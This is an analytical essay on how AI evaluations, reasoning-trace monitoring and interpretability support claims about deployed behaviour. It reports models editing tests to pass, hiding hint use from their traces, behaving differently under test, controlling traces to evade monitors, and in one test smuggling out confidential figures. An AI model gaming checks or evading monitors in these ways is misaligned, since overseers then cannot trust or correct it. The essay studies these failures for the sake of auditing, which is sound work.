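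Reynolds checks an inference from a test to use by describing both settings under five headings: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. On a benchmark, the object might be a bare model that answers questions about supplied texts. At a law firm, it might be the same model plus a search tool, a database and a lawyer who reviews each memo. Wherever the two descriptions differ, someone has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Vendors of legal research tools once advertised their products as free of hallucination without such evidence, on the grounds that the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation that Reynolds cites found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two of the leading tools.

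Two sound studies may not together show that a system's final output is reliable. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about text it is given, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. Neither study measures how often the search tool misses a crucial case. If it does so on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only for invented citations, one final memo in five will still be seriously defective.

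A harder case arises when the studies do match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect and Z whether the final memo has one. The quantity the firm wants is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible values of D. A benchmark study can supply P(D | B). A study of lawyers' reviews typically supplies P(Z | D), averaged over all the systems. The firm can substitute it for P(Z | D, B) only if, once it knows whether a draft is defective, the benchmark score says nothing more about whether the lawyers will fix it.

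Suppose, using invented numbers, that a low-scoring system produces 180 defects in 1,000 drafts and a high-scoring one produces 20. Lawyers catch 180 of the 200 defects, or 90%, so the firm expects the high-scoring system to leave two defects per 1,000 memos. But the low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, and the lawyers catch 175 of its 180 defects. The high-scoring system mostly omits relevant cases, and they catch only five of its 20 defects. The high-scoring system therefore leaves 15 defects in the final memos and the low-scoring one leaves five, so the firm would buy the wrong system even though both studies were accurate.

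A local test can avoid the chain. In Reynolds's constructed example, a firm tries one system on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, and will accept final defects in at most 3% of memos. After review, one termination memo is defective. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm can use the system for termination clauses. Eighteen notice memos are defective, and even the lower bound, 5.9%, is above the limit. When the firm inserts irrelevant cases into the search results for termination clauses, two memos are defective and the upper bound is 3.11%. Reynolds counts that result as unresolved because it shows neither that the system is robust nor that it fails.

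The local test cannot show whether the original benchmark predicts performance at the firm, because it includes only one system and therefore only one score. It replaces the benchmark, which gives advocates of output testing a strong position, because they now need to predict only how the same system will handle further requests of the same kind under the same review. The test does not support predictions about the next version of the model.

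Average scores can hide details needed to apply a test result elsewhere. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the median change in the average score was under 0.7 percentage points, while the median of the average change on individual questions was 6.8 points. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others. Users whose work resembles the questions that got worse could not tell this from the average.

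### One model, two interfaces

Researchers usually test a model through its programming interface (API), which lets software send it prompts directly, but most people use a chat product, which adds its own instructions and filters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for ChatGPT users who hadn't logged in. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a broader safety test. They asked each question through both interfaces, three times with web search and three times without, collecting 4,812 responses.

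| Benchmark | Web search | Accuracy through the API | Accuracy through the chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The API's scores predicted the chat product's average accuracy fairly well, with errors of two to four points. The direction of the error wasn't predictable, since search put the chat product ahead of the API on SafetyBench. Turning search on also changed the API's score on that benchmark more than changing the interface did.

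Individual answers were less predictable. On BBQ without search, two API responses to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, two chat responses 10.0%, and an API response and a chat response 13.0%. Switching interfaces therefore adds some disagreement, but most of the 13.0% would also occur between two chat sessions. Cited web pages overlapped much less than answers did. With search on, only 4% of the pages cited for a question appeared through both interfaces, though some of that gap may be ordinary variation between searches.

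Encarnación and colleagues found that the model's refusals often disappeared when they asked again, and they argue that a safeguard is useless if resubmitting a question gets round it. The general point is fair, but their evidence is six refusals on four questions, all from a multiple-choice test of bias. This is weak evidence about whether the model's refusals of dangerous requests are equally unstable.

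### Checking a test before running it

An auditor can sometimes tell, without running any model, that a test cannot answer a question. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) list the ways a system might behave, then check whether the planned test would separate those that have the property of interest from those that don't. They prove that a test can identify the property if and only if any two listed behaviours that differ in the property would produce different results.

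Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether a model changes its answer when it should and only then. Their example uses logic puzzles in which a statement is true, false or unknown. If all clerks are insured and Ana is a clerk, "Ana is insured" is true. The answer becomes "unknown" if the fact about Ana's job is replaced with something irrelevant, but stays "true" if a fact about Ben is added. They listed seven behaviours, including always updating correctly, never changing the answer and changing it after any edit.

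All seven behaviours give the same correct answers on the original puzzles, so a perfect score there is consistent with all of them. The full design combines three versions of each puzzle, six ways of assigning letters to the answers and two ways of reading the model's choice. Together, these 36 combinations separate all seven behaviours. But any one of 26 pairs of combinations is enough to distinguish the correct behaviour from the other six. Each pair includes one edit that changes the answer and one that doesn't.

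Luo and colleagues also tested two small and now dated models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across six kinds of change in the correct answer, the models answered 62.0% of the original puzzles correctly but responded correctly to both edits only 32.4% of the time. The second figure could not have exceeded the first, because a success also required the right original answer, but the gap is large. An earlier pilot shows where the problem lay. When the models had answered the original puzzle correctly, they kept their answer after a harmless edit 92% of the time but changed it when they should have only 17% of the time. A test that used only harmless edits would have rated them as impressively stable. (The two kinds of edit also differed in form, since one replaced a statement and the other added one, so the meaning of the edit may not explain the whole difference.)

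The bank could have used the same method to work out on paper that its 3,000 applications do not distinguish between A, B and C, and that an application from a good payer with a disfavoured postcode separates A from B and C only if it arrives in ordinary use. But the guarantee covers only the behaviours on the list, which has the same role as the bound on states in Moore's theorem. A two-part test that works perfectly on seven behaviours could fail if there is an eighth.

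### What could settle the dispute

Output testers can make their predictions safer by drawing tests from real use. If the bank tests its assistant on a random sample of last month's applications, the test cases will differ systematically from future ones only if applications change over time. Realistic cases also contain fewer cues that the system is being tested, which by Santos-Grueiro's inequality reduces how much its behaviour can differ between testing and use. Some cues are hard to remove when testing agents, though. An auditor who replays a customer's request for a flight can't let the agent spend the customer's money again, and the agent may notice that the payment system is fake.

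Monitoring a system after release means observing its use directly, so no prediction is needed. It could have caught Grok's response to the meme. But the first victims are harmed before anyone can respond, and some errors are never discovered. If B refuses a good applicant, the bank never learns that she would have repaid the loan. Monitoring would therefore miss the fault that matters most in B, unless the bank also had someone review a sample of refusals.

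Auditors can also state their assumptions about which differences matter. The bank might write that its assistant's decisions depend only on the form's contents, and not on when or how the form arrives. Moore's argument still holds, but the bank now has a specific claim it can try to disprove, rather than an unlimited number of other possible machines to rule out. It can submit the same form at noon and at midnight, alone and in a batch.

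For a given system, the most decisive evidence would come from comparing its decisions on the same inputs in both settings. The bank would take 3,000 random applications that the assistant had already decided in ordinary use and submit them again in its usual test. It would submit each one twice, to measure how often the assistant's decision changes even within the test. If the assistant is C, it will approve good payers whom it refused in use, and the critics will have been right about this system. If all 3,000 decisions match, the earlier formula for clean runs puts the rate of mismatches below about 0.1%, and the bank can trust its test for applications of that kind while the assistant stays the same. Because B would also pass this comparison, the bank would still need to check separately that the matching decisions were good.

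This comparison works for loans because the bank makes thousands of similar decisions and can survive some bad ones. It can't settle the dispute for an agent that might misuse a once-in-a-decade opportunity, because a sample of ordinary use probably won't include one.

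## Do reasoning traces show what produced the answer?

An agent may get the chance to act on a bad intention only once in a decade. An auditor who can't wait that long might read what the agent writes before it acts, hoping to find the intention early. Many researchers treat such reasoning traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built traces into their models or datasets, 244 also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did. Whether this trust is justified depends partly on what the reader wants to learn from a trace.

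### A false explanation can still be useful

A trace is faithful if it reflects the real causes of an answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect a particular behaviour. An unfaithful trace can still be very useful to a monitor, though arguments about traces often treat the two properties as the same.

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. It writes "This test looks out of date, so I'll change it to expect the current result", edits the test and reports success. The engineers then repeat the task with tests that are plainly up to date, and the agent writes the same sentence and makes the same edit. The age of the test evidently had nothing to do with it. The agent probably edits tests because its training rewarded passing them, so the reason in the trace is false. But anyone who reads the trace learns that the agent is about to alter a test,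 which is what a supervisor needs to know. (The reverse can also happen, if an accurate trace is in a shorthand that nobody else can follow.)

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) relies on this distinction. METR accepts that auditors can't take everything in a trace at face value, but asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggest that they might. METR recommends thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning. Like someone's rough working for a long sum, such a trace can show what was worked out without explaining why.

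### The hint experiment

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so they test faithfulness by adding a cause of their own. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a typical procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and trace.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed and now matches the hint.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

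For example, a model might answer B to a chemistry question, then switch to C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. The new trace counts as faithful if it mentions the professor, and unfaithful if it derives C from boiling points and leaves the professor out.

*Lie to Me* put 498 questions to 12 models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The model changed its answer to match the hint in 10,276 (29%) of the 35,856 runs that included one.

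Some of those changes may be due to chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model changes its answer to 12% of four-option questions when someone repeats the question, and is equally likely to switch to any of the other three options. It would then match the hint by chance in 4% of runs. If it matched the hint in 29% of runs overall, about one in seven of those matches would be due to chance, and a trace that didn't mention the hint would be accurate in those cases.

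In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. According to the essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the models' final answers, but none of the traces mentioned it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The traces from these models also often omitted hints the models had used.

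The result depends heavily on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4% of cases, only in its final answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Reading the traces would therefore have revealed the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for the final answers. Although traces often fall short as explanations, they can still contain much more information than the answers do.

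*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace shouldn't be scored as unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint, since that scoring assumes a step-by-step narrative could capture everything the model computes. The objection is partly fair, because any account of a calculation with billions of numbers must omit nearly all of them. But an omission matters more when it concerns what the auditor is checking. Leaving out the postcode would mislead the bank in a way that leaving out the model's knowledge of English grammar would not.

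Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary prompts and found them at fairly low rates. In one type, the model reached its answer through a blatantly illogical step without acknowledging it. To test whether models recognised these errors, the researchers had each model judge its own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning turned off, flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such an error. The researchers take results like this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the other 56 questions, so flagging all 13 is weak evidence that it knew.

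### Why the difficulty of the task matters

A language model usually does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, which is one pass through its layers. That is enough for an easy question, but for a harder one the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long multiplication. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this limits what a model can leave out of its trace. If the model can act on a hint within one pass, the trace may be a justification written after the fact, but otherwise the working has to appear in the trace.

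Emmons's group tested this only on Gemini models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could normally answer correctly, since a model that doesn't know the answer has a good reason to accept a hint.

The simple hint was a wrong answer in a line of metadata next to the question. The complex hint gave the wrong answer as a puzzle, such as (X + D) mod 4, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the total is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. The researchers then calculated

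Δ = concealed-following rate − baseline rate.

The concealed-following rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the hinted answer and its trace doesn't acknowledge the hint. The baseline is how often the model picks the same answer without a hint, which accounts for chance matches.

With simple hints, Δ was above zero for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B stayed at 17, but it received a different kind of puzzle, so its figure isn't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but when it did, it nearly always wrote out the working in its trace.

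These results fit the theory, but they have another possible explanation. A model that ignores a complex hint may be unable to solve the puzzle without writing out the steps, or it may be less willing to use a planted answer that it has to work out. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the two.

They also measured how much each model needed its trace, as its accuracy at decoding the hints with a trace minus its accuracy without one. A model that decodes 98% of a set of hints with a trace and 30% without scores 0.68. The scores varied greatly between models on the same puzzles. Most models needed the trace for hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but it improved Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

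One reason may be that the multiplication is easier than it looks. The hint requires only the remainder when the product is divided by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. A model can find it without multiplying 42,098 by 4,657. An auditor therefore can't judge from how hard a task looks whether a model has to write its reasoning down, and should test this instead.

The models often wrote out their working even when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and puzzle type, they followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time, even on puzzles they could solve in a single pass. This is encouraging for monitoring, but nobody had given the models an incentive to hide their reasoning, and training could remove their tendency to show it if that tendency is only a habit.

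Auditors also can't fully rely on hard tasks forcing a model to write out its reasoning. A long sabotage plan may be impossible without written notes, but the notes needn't include the incriminating part. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum commentary from September 2026, compares this to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook but can still use it for train times.

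### How training can make traces less informative

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Problems arise if the grader also scores the trace. Suppose the coding agent gets 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if its trace mentions editing a test. Suppose also that an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and an edited test always passes. The average scores are then:

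| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.4 |
| Edits the test and mentions it | 0 |
| Edits the test and doesn't mention it | 1 |

The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but training will favour cheating that the trace doesn't mention. If the grader had ignored the trace, cheating would have scored 1 whether or not the trace mentioned it. The agent would still have learned to cheat, but the scores would not have rewarded it for leaving the edits out of its trace, where a supervisor could have found them. Dhoot and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and others, which found that training a model against a monitor that reads its traces can obscure its reasoning while the misbehaviour continues.

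For this reason, OpenAI aims to keep traces away from automated graders during reinforcement learning, but graders accidentally saw traces in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI argued that this hadn't damaged monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A small amount of accidental grading may do little harm, but this doesn't show that routine grading is harmless.

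Traces can also change without anyone setting out to train them. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to versions of OLMo-3 that its developers had published from successive stages of training. After general training, the model first learns to imitate worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

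| After training on | Followed the hint | Share of those that concealed it | Share of concealing traces that still named the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 19% | 43% | 48% |
| Pairs of responses | 15% | 57% | 57% |
| Checkable problems | 10% | 51% | 76% |

After the first stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After the second, it tended more to construct an argument that appeared to reach the hinted answer independently. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate that the model followed the hint and concealed it in 8%, 9% and 5% of all runs. The traces therefore became less open, while concealed following rose only slightly and then fell. These results cover one family of models, and the fall in concealment at the last stage wasn't statistically significant.

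The last column gives a real example of traces that fail as explanations but are still useful to a monitor. After the final stage, about three-quarters of the traces that did not mention the model's reliance on the hint still named the metadata that contained it. A monitor that searched for references to the metadata would have flagged those traces for review.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring traces. Its earlier *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading traces can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. OpenAI has published much of its test suite so that other developers can report comparable results.

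OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the tests work. OpenAI gives Astra a task, then asks another model, called the monitor, how Astra went about it. The question may be whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it was trying to cheat. Sometimes the monitor sees only the trace, sometimes only the actions and final output, and sometimes everything. The score is

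g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share the monitor flags among cases with the behaviour, and the true negative rate is the share it doesn't flag among cases without it. Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging indiscriminately. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

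Monitors that could read Astra's traces still did much better than those that saw only its actions. But at most trace lengths, monitors with access to traces did worse with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when traces were longer. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, though that isn't always a sign of openness. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them more clumsily.

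On a set of health questions that OpenAI calls "Patient Opinion", Astra's traces were less revealing than Sol's, even when they were the same length. Material that OpenAI added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons given in the traces seemed unrelated to it. Astra's final answers cited the material more often than Sol's did. An auditor who had learned from the open-weight models to trust the trace over the answer would have relied on the less informative of the two.

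Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its trace. OpenAI gave models instructions about their traces, such as to avoid certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When told not to reason about a history question, Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, which could not have produced the answer, and then answered correctly. Only months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described the lack of such control as reassuring. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade monitors, though apparently only on tasks it could do without written reasoning.

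Models can solve a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured the length of competition mathematics problem that a model solves half the time under this condition. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Even if Astra's true figure is half as large, some tasks that once required written reasoning no longer do.

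The cause of this is disputed. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's traces, and more confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain its greater control over them. It found that this control increased along with the model's ability to work without a trace. Critics point to Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the calculation through the same layers more than once, so the model can do more before it writes anything. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts are less worried about the effect on Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that outsiders can see less of a model's reasoning when it happens in activations instead of words.

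*Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether greater general ability explains the whole decline, because Astra's ability to reason without a trace jumped far above the earlier trend. The correlation OpenAI found doesn't settle this. If looping improved Astra's ability to reason without a trace, and that ability made the trace easier to control, the two would rise together even though the architecture was a cause. Training two smaller models that differ only in looping would be more informative.

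Astra's lower monitorability also makes OpenAI's other evidence about it harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If both models misbehaved equally often, but the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would also receive half as many flags. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely for destructive actions, which monitors can often recognise without seeing the reasoning trace. It is more plausible for subtler misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor work.

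### Three assistants, one explanation

Suppose all three of the bank's assistants write, before each of the 3,000 test decisions, that they are relying on the applicant's repayment history. This is true for A, and for C during the test, but false for B, because the postcode determines its decisions. Since every favoured applicant in the test also has a good history, B can always cite repayment history as a plausible reason for a decision based on postcode.

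The bank can conclude that each assistant can justify its decisions by repayment history and that none openly relied on the postcode in these cases, but not that repayment history determined the decisions. Checking a postcode against a list takes very little calculation, so B can do it without writing it down. An elaborate scheme to defraud the bank would be more likely to leave signs in the trace.

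The more often an assistant like B would mention the postcode, the more strongly its absence from the traces favours A. If B would mention it in 10% of its traces, independently, and A never would, 50 traces without a mention would favour A over B by about 194 to 1. If B would mention it in only one trace in 10,000, all 3,000 traces together would favour A by just 1.35 to 1. The bank doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth, so it can't say whether the lack of mentions is strong evidence or almost none. A trace that gives the postcode as a reason for refusal is much easier to interpret, and the bank should follow it up.

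The bank can learn more by treating the postcode as the hint in its paired tests and reading the traces from pairs in which the decision changes. B will refuse good payers when the form gives a disfavoured postcode, but its trace might attribute the refusal to a single late phone bill. The bank would then know that B's decisions depend on the postcode and that its traces don't reveal this. For C, the bank would have to submit the pairs as ordinary applications.

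The bank can also alter the trace, for example by inserting three missed payments into the reasoning. If the assistant still approves the loan, that part of the trace probably had little influence on the decision. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work in which the answer often stayed the same when researchers cut short or corrupted the stated reasoning.

### Measuring monitorability for one task

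Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose having a language model score traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They found that several leading models of the time did well on both. The method takes few resources, and a developer could use it to detect that traces are getting worse, but it can't answer the bank's question. B's traces on the 3,000 applications are legible, and anyone who applied their repayment reasoning would reach B's decisions, so the traces would score highly on coverage even though they give the wrong cause.

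To test whether traces show what produced a decision, the bank needs cases in which it knows the cause. Repeated paired tests would show which decisions the postcode changes. The bank would then mix traces from those decisions with traces from decisions the postcode doesn't affect, and give them unlabelled to whoever will read traces in practice. That reader would judge whether the postcode changed each decision. Comparing their answers with those of a second reader, who sees only the decisions and the application forms, would show how much the traces add.

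Suppose the reader of the traces flags 90 of 100 postcode-driven decisions and 5 of 100 others. An unflagged trace then lowers by a factor of 9.5 the odds that the postcode decided the case, so reading the traces is well worth the trouble. If the reader flags only 20 of the 100 postcode-driven decisions, the factor is about 1.2, and the bank would do better to spend its money on more paired tests.

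If the postcode never changes the assistant's decisions, the bank has no positive cases to test the reader on. It could train a copy of the assistant to follow B's rule, but the copy might write about postcodes more freely, or less freely, than a model that had learned the rule on its own. The result would also apply only to that version of the assistant, so the bank would have to repeat the measurement whenever the vendor replaced the model. A reader who had learned to catch this behaviour in Sol's traces might find nothing useful in Astra's.

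## Do features found inside a model explain its behaviour?

If B's reasoning traces never mention the postcode, the bank's auditor can look for it in B's activations. Researchers disagree about how useful this would be. Some think internal evidence can reveal causes that behaviour alone can't. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can behave identically, as A and B do in the bank's test, while one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut.

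Other researchers worry that internal methods produce convincing explanations too easily. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. An auditor who finds a "creditworthiness" feature in B should therefore check whether the same method would find one in such a network.

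### Information a model contains and information it uses

Suppose the auditor trains a probe for the postcode on each of the three lending assistants, using forms that mix good and bad repayment histories with both kinds of postcode. In the 3,000 test applications, postcode and repayment history always go together, so a probe trained on them might learn to detect the history instead. Each probe predicts the postcode accurately from its assistant's activations, because the postcode is on the form.

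Next, the auditor ablates the postcode direction while each assistant decides the test applications. Only B's decisions change, which distinguishes it from A, something the probe alone couldn't do. But C passes along with A, because it also ignores the postcode in tests. Like the test itself, an ablation run only on test inputs can't show how C treats ordinary applications. To catch C, the auditor would have to ablate the postcode direction during ordinary decisions, or first disable whatever C uses to recognise a test.

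Researchers have also found information in real networks that the networks barely use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes models that process strings of brackets. Probes could read from the activations how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the nested structure, and which bracket was the latest one still open (the "top of the stack"). Ablating the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the connection that carried the top of the stack made performance collapse.

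A probe can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching, which copies activations from one input into the model's calculation for another, to study image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the calculation that represented the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. An auditor who ablated only what a probe could read well would have tested the final layer and missed the effect in the middle layers.

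*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusals to show what each kind of evidence allows a researcher to claim. If activations at one layer predict when the model will refuse, refusal can be read from that layer. The layer may still play no part in refusing, since an earlier one could affect both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to trick the model.

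Joshi and colleagues treat claims about a single case separately. Suppose ablating the postcode direction reverses 30% of B's refusals. An applicant can't tell from that average whether she would have got the loan. The auditor would have to repeat the ablation on her application, and the result would apply only to her.

An accurate probe doesn't always show where to intervene in a model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Considering how each feature was activated helped find more of the influential ones, but the researchers still had to ablate features to tell which had an effect.

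### What labels on neurons can support

Much internal evidence is labelled in plain English, which makes it easy to forget that the evidence may only be a correlation. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful about this in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They gave the model 54 moral prompts, 31 of which were versions of the trolley problem, where someone can save five people from a runaway trolley but one other person will die as a result. They used software from the research group Transluce to list and describe the neurons that were unusually active. For each neuron, the software generates candidate descriptions from examples that activate it and keeps the one that best predicts its activity.

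Dasdan and colleagues counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "fairness" or "guilt". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in an unrelated sense. About 5% of the listed neurons qualified in each of their four groups of prompts. When they ranked the neurons by activity, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third in the two groups of trolley prompts and ninth in the other two.

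Dasdan and colleagues argue that the 5% does not show that ethics plays little part in the model's answers, nor does the high ranking show that it plays a large part. A model could reason competently about a medical dilemma using neurons labelled "medicine" and "numbers", and a very active neuron may have no influence on the verdict. They distinguish four things an audit could measure: how common ethics-related neurons are, how highly they rank, what the model recommends, and whether those neurons contribute to the recommendation. They did not measure the last of these.

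The ranking is also hard to interpret because the activity scores cover both the prompt and the model's reply. An ethics-related neuron could rank highly because the reply contains moral language, even if it was inactive while the model read the dilemma. When the researchers asked the model to rank a list of moral values, the highest-placed ethics-related neuron came 78th, despite the moral vocabulary in the question.

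The neuron analysis also used only one reply to each prompt, so it can't show how much the results would vary if the prompts were repeated. Two trolley prompts were identical except for their spacing, yet the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron came fourth for one and second for the other, and only six of the ten most active neurons appeared in both lists. Relabelling one particular neuron would also change the overall ranking results.

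Dasdan and colleagues say their study describes activity that matches certain labels and suggests neurons worth testing. Only interventions could show whether those neurons influence moral verdicts. The researchers also call for repeated replies, human checks of the labels, and paraphrases that keep the moral content but change the setting. Nobody can tell whether 5% is high or low without comparable prompts on subjects other than morality.

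Some feature labels turn out to be unsupported when tested. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested 37 candidate "reasoning" features in Llama 3.1 8B, and none met its criteria for genuine reasoning. They seemed instead to respond to cues such as formal writing, technical vocabulary and conversational phrases. A language model made these judgements, so they could be wrong. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that a feature carries out reasoning just because it is active while the model reasons.

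### One behaviour, many explanations

Intervening on a model shows that a component matters, but a different component might support an equally good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network's mechanism single out one explanation. They were applying an idea from statistics, where a quantity is "identifiable" if the data could in principle determine it uniquely.

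They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had learned XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to calculate it, including these two:

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The two formulas give the same output for every input but have different intermediate steps. Someone who wants to know how the network calculates XOR has to find out which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

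One common strategy starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that calculated XOR perfectly, then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps such as AND and OR. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations.

The other strategy starts with a formula and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps. A match is perfect if changing a step in the formula always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. All of these matches met a standard that requires interventions, so intervening doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

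When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to calculate several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these networks but also has far more to do, so the experiments don't show how many interpretations to expect for it. The researchers accept this limit, but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear in large models should explain why.

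For many audits, these counts make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same formula in different neurons, a difference that would rarely matter to a bank. In all 45,543 interpretations, the output depends on both inputs, as it must to calculate XOR. Similarly, explanations may agree that B converts a postcode into a refusal but differ on how. Such differences matter more when an auditor wants to predict behaviour in untested cases. Correct formulas for XOR give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs, but two explanations of a language model could match on every prompt tested and differ on the next.

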